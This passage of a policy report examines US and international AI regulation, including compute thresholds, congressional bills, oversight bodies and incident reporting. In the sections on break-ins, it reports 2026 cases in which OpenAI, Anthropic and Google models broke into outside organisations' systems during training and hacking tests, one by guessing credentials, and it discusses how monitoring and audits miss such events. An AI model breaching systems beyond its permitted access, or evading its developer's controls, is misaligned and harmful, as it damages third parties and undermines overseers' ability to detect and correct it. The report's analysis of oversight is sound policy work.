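| Years later | Needs fall threefold a year | Needs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The capability also drops below the European line after about two years and one month at the threefold rate, or about 15 months at the sixfold rate. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, which is close to a threefold drop each year. Its plausible range ran from about 1.8-fold to a little over fivefold, so sixfold is a pessimistic case.

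A developer could therefore release a model in 2029 that has the dangerous abilities of a 2026 frontier model but was trained with too little compute for either threshold to apply. Training compute also doesn't account for some other ways to make a model capable, such as training a small model on a large model's answers or letting a model do more calculation while it works on a problem.

The decay matters less if lawmakers only want to cover the leading developers. Those companies have mostly used efficiency gains to build more capable models, and their largest training runs have kept growing. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross 10^26, so a law aimed at the few leaders would eventually need a higher threshold. Lawmakers would need a lower threshold if they wanted to cover a particular danger, such as the ability to hack a bank.

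### Does an ageing threshold prove ignorance?

Specialists in AI policy proposed compute thresholds, and many of them knew the numbers would become outdated. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should be used as an initial filter to identify models for closer examination. On this view, a threshold is useful even though it misses some risky models and flags many harmless ones.

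Several of the rules reflect this advice, and their drafters understood that a single fixed number would not be enough. The European Commission can change the EU threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose one. California told a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027. Biden's order set a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological data, because a smaller specialised model might help someone make a weapon.

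But experts disagreed about whether a rough filter was good enough. Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and was changing too quickly. Cohere develops models itself, so she had a stake in the question, but the decay calculation supports her argument. More technical knowledge might not have settled the choice for a legislator who consulted both sides.

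In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that covered only very large and expensive models, warning that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later, he signed a law that used the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The new law put much lighter duties on developers, which makes an imprecise threshold easier to defend, and it followed a report by experts he had convened. But developers had also fought the first bill much harder. Newsom knew the threshold's weakness both times, so ignorance of it can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

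Lawmakers could instead base duties on what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would take this approach, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Capability is closer to the danger legislators care about, but someone has to test for it, and the developer usually has the best access to the model.

### The case that incentives matter more

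A legislator can understand an issue perfectly and still vote the way their party, donors or constituents want. If these pressures determine most votes, teaching legislators about AI will change little.

Money at least affects whom congressional offices listen to. In Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of the offices that these people were donors. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when their office had been told. The experiment did not measure votes, but an office that meets donors more readily hears their version of the facts more often, so incentives can influence what legislators know as well as how they use that knowledge.

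Party conflict over AI has grown as the subject has become more familiar. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022, and reports a survey of 129 state legislative offices. Early on, legislators from both parties often compromised and deferred to nonpartisan experts. The parties had not yet settled on opposing positions, and sponsors could avoid existing party disputes by presenting a bill as a matter of, for instance, insurance or education. Compromise became harder once lobbying was better organised and bills proposed stronger rules.

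Only about 2 per cent of the offices contacted answered the survey, and the case studies cover only bills that passed, so the sample may exaggerate early cooperation. Still, legislators presumably knew more about AI in 2025 than in 2019, but they agreed less. Expert advice may have the most influence before the parties have chosen sides.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters later tried and failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

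Senators' technical knowledge varied widely, but nearly all of them voted against the moratorium, so differences in knowledge can't explain how they voted. Industry lobbying alone doesn't explain the vote either, because much of the technology industry wanted the moratorium. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had opposed it, which gave senators reasons to protect their own states' laws.

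Senators also agreed less than the near-unanimous result suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and defeat was certain. Members who wanted national rules and members who wanted no AI rules could both have had reasons to support a moratorium, so even a closer vote would have revealed little about what senators understood.

### The Great American AI Act

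Obernolte and Trahan's draft law of June 2026 is a better example, because Obernolte has more technical training than almost anyone in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would require companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Each violation could cost them up to $1 million per day.

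The draft also defined catastrophic risk as any foreseeable risk that a model would kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting harmfully with no real human oversight. The draft would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models, in law and given it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. This level of detail suggests that expertise affects what a bill contains.

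Technical knowledge didn't produce a majority for the draft. The provision that attracted the most opposition would have blocked state laws on how developers build models, for a period of three years. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about dangerous AI. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, Senator Marsha Blackburn had already released a rival draft that would override state laws only where they conflicted with it. Her draft would also require audits for political bias.

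These disputes are mostly about who should hold power, so training in machine learning wouldn't settle them. Some technical facts are relevant, such as whether a developer can realistically follow different rules in different states. But two legislators who agreed on those facts could still disagree about whether California or Congress should write the rules.

Congressional procedure was another obstacle. Saxena reported that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split most of it into 11 bills. The Science Committee approved the ones sent to it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

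### States that passed laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier models. Their legislators have no evident technical advantage over members of Congress, so a lack of expertise can't be the main reason that Congress hasn't done the same. Transformer counted 1,346 AI bills in 48 states in 2026, though most bills in any legislature fail.

Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in all three states, which made it easier to pass a law. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the state Assembly, has a master's degree in computer science. Both he and Obernolte had the training to write a detailed bill, but Bores needed votes mainly from his own party, while Obernolte needed support from both parties and several committees.

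Legislators can rely on other people's technical knowledge, so the states' experience doesn't show that such knowledge is unimportant. California's law drew on the report by Newsom's experts, and sponsors in other states could copy California's definitions. Most members can vote on a bill without understanding the technology, but the legislature needs access to someone who does.

### Congress since October 2026

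Obernolte hoped the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act when the House returned in November. He said the pieces of the original draft could then be combined into one bill for a floor vote in December. In early December, House and Senate committees questioned Nvidia's executives, but about chip exports.

Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control which bills get a hearing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits, so those parts have the best chance of returning. The three-year block on state laws will probably have a harder time, even if every member understands what it does.

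## What can outside overseers see of AI systems in use?

A few public bodies already examine frontier models while Congress debates new rules. When a developer submits a model for testing, they can learn a good deal about it by setting it tasks and watching the results, but they can learn very little about what it does once people are using it. Learning that requires reading logs of the model's activity, which the developer usually holds. If people have downloaded the model onto their own computers, even the developer has no logs.

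Internal deployment is even harder to see, because outsiders may not know that the model exists. In 2026, AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers during the companies' own training and testing, and most of these intrusions went unnoticed for weeks or months.

### What each overseer can demand

| Overseer | What it can demand | What it receives | Can it stop a release? |
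|---|---|---|---|
| US testing office (CAISSI) | Nothing | Models before and after release, under voluntary agreements | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Models to test, with developers' consent | No |
| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models, reports of serious incidents | Mostly material that the developer prepares | Yes, within the EU, through the European Commission |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of internal risk assessments, reports of critical safety incidents | The developer's own account | No, though the state's attorney general can seek fines |

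The American testing office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job includes making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks", such as help with hacking or chemical weapons. It is also supposed to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation.

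Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could measure the models' full capabilities. No congressional committee has that kind of access. As Edwards describes them, however, the agreements cover access to models, which doesn't let CAISI see how customers or the developers' own staff are using them.

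Congress gave the office only $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Meta alone spent more than twice that on lobbying in 2025. A government loan brought the office's total for the year to about $15 million, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the UK institute's budget at eight times the office's because it leaves out the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

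More money would not oblige anyone to act on the office's findings. Transformer reports that the Trump administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. The office seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision, which cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders fought over. So the government can sometimes find a legal way to stop a model, but it doesn't have to consult its own testers first.

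The office has also lost some of its independence. The administration removed a new director within days of appointing him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. ABC News adds that staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress the office's findings to please the industry, while supporters think being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money.

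The office has also stopped publishing its research. Transformer dates the halt to June, though NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. The halt may have come just after that assessment, or it may not cover foreign models. When results aren't published, members of Congress can't use them to question a developer, and other researchers can't check whether the tests were sound.

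The UK AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer considers it more influential within its own government. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. The comparison may be unfair to the American office, because it does some of its testing in classified settings and developers decide what goes into a system card. It still suggests that a government tester without legal powers can find real problems if it has enough staff and companies cooperate.

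### The EU and California

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but they also work on other parts of the law and on promoting AI in Europe.

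Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the office "without undue delay". The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If an agent broke into a government website and read some statistics, that might not count. A developer could also argue that the rules for general-purpose models don't cover an experimental model it never intended to sell, because they apply to models that a company places on the EU market.

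California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card with the same information is enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so the law requires what most leading developers already do. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

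SB 53 is unusual in covering companies' internal use of AI. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule", including a longer one, if it tells the office in writing (Mayer Brown, 2025). Under *SB 53*, developers can submit the summaries confidentially, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

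The summaries cover risk assessments and needn't list incidents or include logs, so they are a poor way to learn what a model has done. A developer also can't report something it hasn't noticed. A company that sent its summary for the second quarter of 2026 in early July could honestly have omitted a June break-in that it didn't discover until August. If it then waited for the next summary, the state would have heard about the break-in in October.

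A separate rule requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under most of the definition, an incident counts only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. As far as is known, the 2026 break-ins injured nobody, so developers could reasonably disagree about whether they had to report them. The reports are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether any developer reported them.

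### Four break-ins and their reporting delays

A reporting delay includes both the time before the developer discovers an incident and the time the developer then waits before telling anyone. Better monitoring would shorten the first part, while a legal deadline that starts at discovery would shorten only the second.

On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government received OpenAI's notice 83 days later, on September 10. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the break-in at around 4 or 5 a.m. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the delay as 84 days because it counts from the American date, June 18.

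The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare case.

| | OpenAI: Medicare portal | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: three organisations | Google: three companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | June 19 | July 11–13 | From April | May |
| Developer discovered it | By August 12 | July 20 | July 24 | July |
| Victim learned of it | September 10 | By July 16, on its own | July 27, from Anthropic | From Google, date not public |
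| Developer's part became public | September 24 | July 21 | July 30 | September 18 |
| Time before discovery | Up to 54 days | 7 to 9 days | 85 to 114 days for the earliest case | About 1 to 3 months |
| Discovery to notifying the victim | At least 29 days | Victim already knew of the attack | 3 days | Not public |
| Discovery to public disclosure | At least 43 days | 1 day | 6 days | About 7 weeks or more |

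The table can include only incidents that came to light. If a developer hasn't noticed a break-in, or has told nobody about it, the delay is still running, so the typical delay could be longer than these figures suggest.

Anthropic took a long time to discover its incidents but disclosed them soon after. The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations* reports that the company started reviewing its test records on July 23, found the three cases the next day and told the affected organisations on July 27. The break-ins happened while an outside firm, Irregular, was running hacking tests on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left the tests connected to the internet.

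Overseers can't count on victims to raise the alarm. O'Neill and Ghaffary's *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had detected the intrusions. According to The Tribune, Anthropic had reached only two of the three, so nobody outside the third knows what it saw. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the official Australian investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Hugging Face did raise the alarm, and its case had by far the shortest delay.

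One disclosure led to others. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Australian activity in a review that it started for the same reason. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular, which heard from Anthropic on July 27, said it had told all the relevant developers by the end of the month. According to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, Google told AFP that it had detected its own incidents in July, so it may have found them through Irregular's warning or by itself. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the other cases might have stayed hidden much longer.

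### OpenAI's month of silence

OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case was partly a choice. Its security team had recorded the break-in internally by August 12, so the company knew for at least 29 of the 83 days. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it wanted to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation. Before the Sydney hearing, the company apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

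Waiting did not produce a reliable account. In the September email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys used to get into a system. Later that month, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI said both times that no individual medical records were involved. An early warning marked as preliminary would have let Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, start its own checks in August.

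The Australian government then added its own delays. OpenAI had emailed an address where the public reports security problems, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff did not confirm the weakness until September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived, and the public learned of it on September 24. The government was responsible for the last 14 of the 97 days between the break-in and that announcement. A faster notice from OpenAI would have helped less than it should have, because Australia had no obvious person to receive it.

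Google chose not to announce its incidents and confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought it didn't need to tell the public because its safety checks had worked as intended. In each case its Gemini model had stopped by itself before doing further damage. Google did contact the three affected companies. But when a company decides which incidents are too minor to announce, overseers hear mainly about the ones it considers serious or that journalists discover.

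### Would an inspector have found them?

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs to find its three incidents. Suppose a government inspector had read 1,000 of those runs at random in June, before Anthropic's search. If each incident took place in a single run, the inspector would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For a 50 per cent chance, the inspector would have had to read about 29,000 runs. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age, so random checks would be of little use there.

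To be useful, an inspector would need to know what signs of trouble look like and have software to search all the records for them. Even the developer can miss cases. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, which suggests that its first search either missed it or didn't cover all the relevant tests.

Access to the testing contractors might work better than reading logs. Irregular was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and by late July it knew that several developers had the same problem. If Irregular had been required to notify a regulator, the regulator would have learned of Google's incidents about seven weeks before the public did. It would also have seen a pattern across the industry that each developer could see only in part. But Irregular hadn't noticed the incidents in April or May, so this requirement would have shortened only the delay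 between their discovery and their disclosure.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a rare case in which someone has measured whether an enforcement body can find violations when it has the documents. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to help decide whom to hire or promote must pay an independent auditor to check it for bias every year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The employer must post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

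The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

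The state auditors were reading what the companies had posted publicly, so secrecy doesn't explain what the department missed. They found that department staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 problems were "potential" violations, and the department might have cleared some after a proper investigation. But even if half were false alarms, the department would still have missed most of the violations.

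The department relied heavily on complaints to find other cases, and this worked no better. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Many applicants also have no way of knowing that software rejected them. The department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints.

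The 32 companies were probably the easy cases, because each had posted something to check. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits on only 18. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, since it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider who sees no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has interpreted the law narrowly to exclude its tool, or is ignoring the law.

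New York City has a similar problem inside its own government. In another audit, the state criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State New York, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more honestly or using more AI, but nobody can tell which without an independent count.

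Hiring software is much simpler than a frontier model, and checking a posted summary is easier than judging a test of hacking ability. The audit therefore gives little reason to expect California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes, to notice when an AI company's risk summary is weak. It doesn't show that a well-run agency would fail, because the state auditors found the problems using the same documents.

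### What companies study and what they publish

Published research could show some of what overseers miss, but it concentrates on models before release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classifies 1,178 of them, about 12 per cent, as research on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

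The companies' safety research increasingly dealt with making models follow their developers' intentions and testing them before release. Their attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation and features that persuade users or keep them hooked. Because these problems depend on who is using the model and for how long, tests before release may miss them, as OpenAI's did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

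A count of papers is only a rough guide to what companies know. A developer may study how people use its products every day and publish nothing, because the results are commercially valuable or embarrassing. The count also ends before the incidents of 2026, which gave developers new reasons to examine their models' behaviour. But unpublished research is of little use to overseers. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers more access to data from deployed systems, since almost nobody else can do this work without a company's permission.

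Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how people use the finished model. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people used their main models, and the effects of that use.

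The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the 2025 edition added questions about usage data and monitoring and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies also earn points for disclosing their practices, even bad ones. A company could score well by fully describing dreadful monitoring, and IBM's 95 doesn't mean its models are safer than Google's. The most important result for oversight is that companies that publish long reports on their tests still disclose little about what happens once their models are in use.

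### The case for limited access

Developers have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a system can teach other people to do the same, and a model without safeguards is dangerous if malicious people get hold of it. Every agency that holds such a model or the records of its hacking tests is another target for spies and thieves. The break-ins of 2026 give reason to doubt that government computers are the safest place for this material. Logs of ordinary use also contain customers' medical worries, business plans and source code.

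Trade secrecy is a more awkward reason for withholding information, because a company can claim it to hide an embarrassing result as well as to protect a valuable method. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, though ZwillGen, a law firm, warned that excessive cuts could make the disclosures less useful. The law requires a developer to describe and justify what it has removed and to keep the full version for five years. Investigators can compare the two versions if something goes wrong, but until then the public has to trust the company's judgement.

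False alarms could also do damage. If software that searches agents' records wrongly flagged one run in a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 false reports. Services Australia took five days to confirm a single genuine report. An agency that received hundreds of reports would have to ignore most of them, and it might ignore genuine ones. Developers might also test their models less thoroughly if every odd result led to a public scandal.

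The Medicare case gives this argument some support. The public first heard that an AI agent had hacked a government health portal and might have touched three other sites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor" and the activity at the other three sites "entirely normal". OpenAI was later less definite about one of the three, the Victorian health department, saying it was unclear to what extent the model should have had access to the information it retrieved there. An announcement in August, with less evidence, would probably have caused more alarm.

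But most of these objections apply less to telling the victim, or a regulator that can keep the information confidential, than to telling the public. Anthropic took three days to contact the organisations it had harmed and six to publish, and OpenAI could have warned Services Australia in August without announcing anything. The weakness of confidential reporting is that the public depends on the regulator to act on what it learns. CAISSI is a discouraging example, since its staff can test unreleased models without their safeguards but no longer publish what they find.

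## Which reforms could narrow the gap, and what is known of their effects?

Some proposed reforms would give legislators better technical advice. Others would change what executives gain from a rushed launch, or let outsiders check companies' claims about their models. Researchers have tested few of these reforms on AI developers, and several are only weeks old, so much of the best evidence comes from other industries.

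### Reopening the Office of Technology Assessment

On October 29, 2026, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and four colleagues, including Obernolte and Beyer, introduced a bill to revive the office that Congress stopped funding in 1995. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that a board of legislators from both parties would still approve major studies, but any member or committee could ask for technical help without the board's approval and get an answer within 14 days. The old office usually took one to two years to complete a study, so quick answers would fix its slowness, the weakness that matters most for AI.

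They would also bring back the risk of a row like the one over Ashton Carter's missile-defence paper, which the board hadn't approved. An answer about compute thresholds produced in two weeks could cause a similar row, especially if an engineer on leave from an AI company wrote it. The bill would let such people join for up to a year, with measures against conflicts of interest. It would also require the director to report each year on how the office had divided its work between the parties.

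The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. The bill doesn't specify an amount, and the most recent request was for $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. At its peak the office had 140 staff and a budget of $20 million a year, according to R Street Institute's *Is Congress expanding its knowledge to meet oversight demands?*, although newspapers reported that 200 jobs were lost when it closed. Adjusted for inflation, those figures imply that $6 million would pay for 20 to 27 people. That might be enough to answer members' questions, but probably not to produce many full studies as well.

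Supporters say the office would pay for itself. The Brennan Center for Justice report quotes Senator Chuck Grassley, a former board member, who credited one study with saving $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration, almost 17 times the office's final annual budget. He also said its research on the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which subsidised alternatives to oil, helped save $60 billion. The office can't take all the credit, because oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s and removed much of the case for the subsidies. Neither example shows that the office would improve a law on frontier models, where success would be harder to measure in dollars.

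Opponents can object that GAO and CRS already do much of this work. The bill would require the new office to coordinate with them. The Brennan Center proposes a less disruptive alternative, a hub of about 100 specialists inside GAO's science team. Takano's bill has until January 3 to pass. He introduced earlier versions in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and none advanced.

### More committee staff

Specialists on committee staff could help choose witnesses, write questions and notice when a test result is missing. The Brennan Center reports that the House Science Committee's staff fell by nearly 45 per cent between 1994 and 2016. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, hiring two for each of ten committees would cost $5 million a year, less than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025.

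The evidence that expertise helps bills succeed is suggestive at best. The Brennan Center cites a study in which bills that used research language were 2.2 times as likely to get out of committee and 82 per cent more likely to become law. But an influential sponsor with a good staff is more likely both to cite research and to win votes, so the research may not have caused the success, and a bill's passage doesn't show that it was good.

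Committees might spend extra money on communications staff instead of policy experts. According to R Street, the Judiciary Committee had about 25 policy staff for every communications aide in 2001, and the ratio later fell to closer to five to one. Members who want video clips from hearings have a reason to hire people who can make them. Congress could reserve the money for nonpartisan specialists, or have the Congressional Research Service lend its experts to committees, as the service used to do.

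AI companies also pay far more than Congress does. Britain dealt with the same problem by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. In the United States, however, voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff. According to Transformer, this leaves few politicians willing to argue for more.

A new caucus offers a cheaper way to get advice quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the members plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened. The caucus can act without waiting for a budget, but it can't compel anyone to answer, and some of those contacts may work for the company at fault.

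### Parliamentary offices in Germany and Britain

Germany's parliament set up its own technology assessment office in 1990, and a research institute in Karlsruhe runs it. According to Transformer, Germany was one of the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT's launch. At that point, the old American office would probably still have been collecting reviewers' comments. This suggests that the American office was slow because of its procedures, and that careful advice doesn't have to be slow.

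The British Parliament's Office of Science and Technology mostly writes short briefings, which suit busy members better than long reports. A separate Knowledge Exchange Unit, created in 2018, connects researchers with members and tries to widen the range of people Parliament hears from.

Nobody appears to have measured whether either office changes what legislators decide. Studies of how the British Parliament uses research have relied mainly on asking members and staff what they read and find useful. A better test would compare bills that got a briefing with similar bills that did not, as Zelizer did with veterans' bills.

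The two offices are also imperfect models for Congress. In parliamentary systems, ministries with their own experts draft most important bills, and much of German AI law comes from the European Union. Members of Congress write more of their own legislation, so they may have more use for such an office.

### Paying executives later

A company can make its executives less sensitive to this quarter's share price by requiring them to wait longer to sell their shares. In Stein's model, a manager who sells nothing at today's price has no reason to skip the worthwhile safety test. Since 2018, Britain's corporate governance code has recommended that executives at listed companies wait at least five years after a share award before they can sell all of it. Companies that don't comply must explain why. The restrictions on share sales by Anthropic's co-founders after its listing last at most 365 days.

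Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a long-term orientation create value?*, studied shareholder votes on proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. They compared companies where a proposal narrowly passed with companies where one narrowly failed, because the outcome of a close vote is partly chance. Companies that passed a proposal went on to become more valuable and to invest more in innovation and in relations with groups such as employees and customers. This is better evidence of cause than most studies of short-termism offer, but it comes from ordinary listed companies and doesn't measure accidents.

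Companies may have to pay executives more if shares take longer to vest, because executives value money less when they must wait for it and might lose it. Longer vesting would also do little to change the behavior of a founder who never planned to sell. It also would not address Mark Roe's objection about harm that falls only on strangers, which matters more for AI. A company could partly address that objection by taking back shares from executives who conceal a safety incident, provided someone discovers the concealment.

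### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further than California or New York by including independent audits in its frontier-model law, SB 315. California legislators have proposed two other approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in court if its model hurt someone. AB 1405 would regulate the auditors through a public register and a way to report misconduct.

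The certificate in SB 813 gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit, but it could also protect developers whose audits were lax. If several bodies compete to issue certificates, developers will tend to choose the most lenient one. The state could withdraw its approval from a lenient certifier, but it might not discover the problem until after an accident.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit to review by "independent verification organizations". It would also replace the state laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, as Saxena reported. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed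 to the changes.

None of these laws would by itself make audits reliable. Researchers led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for grading audits. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), they argue that a credible audit needs deep access to the company. An auditor who sees only a summary might honestly approve a test the company had rushed.

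### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

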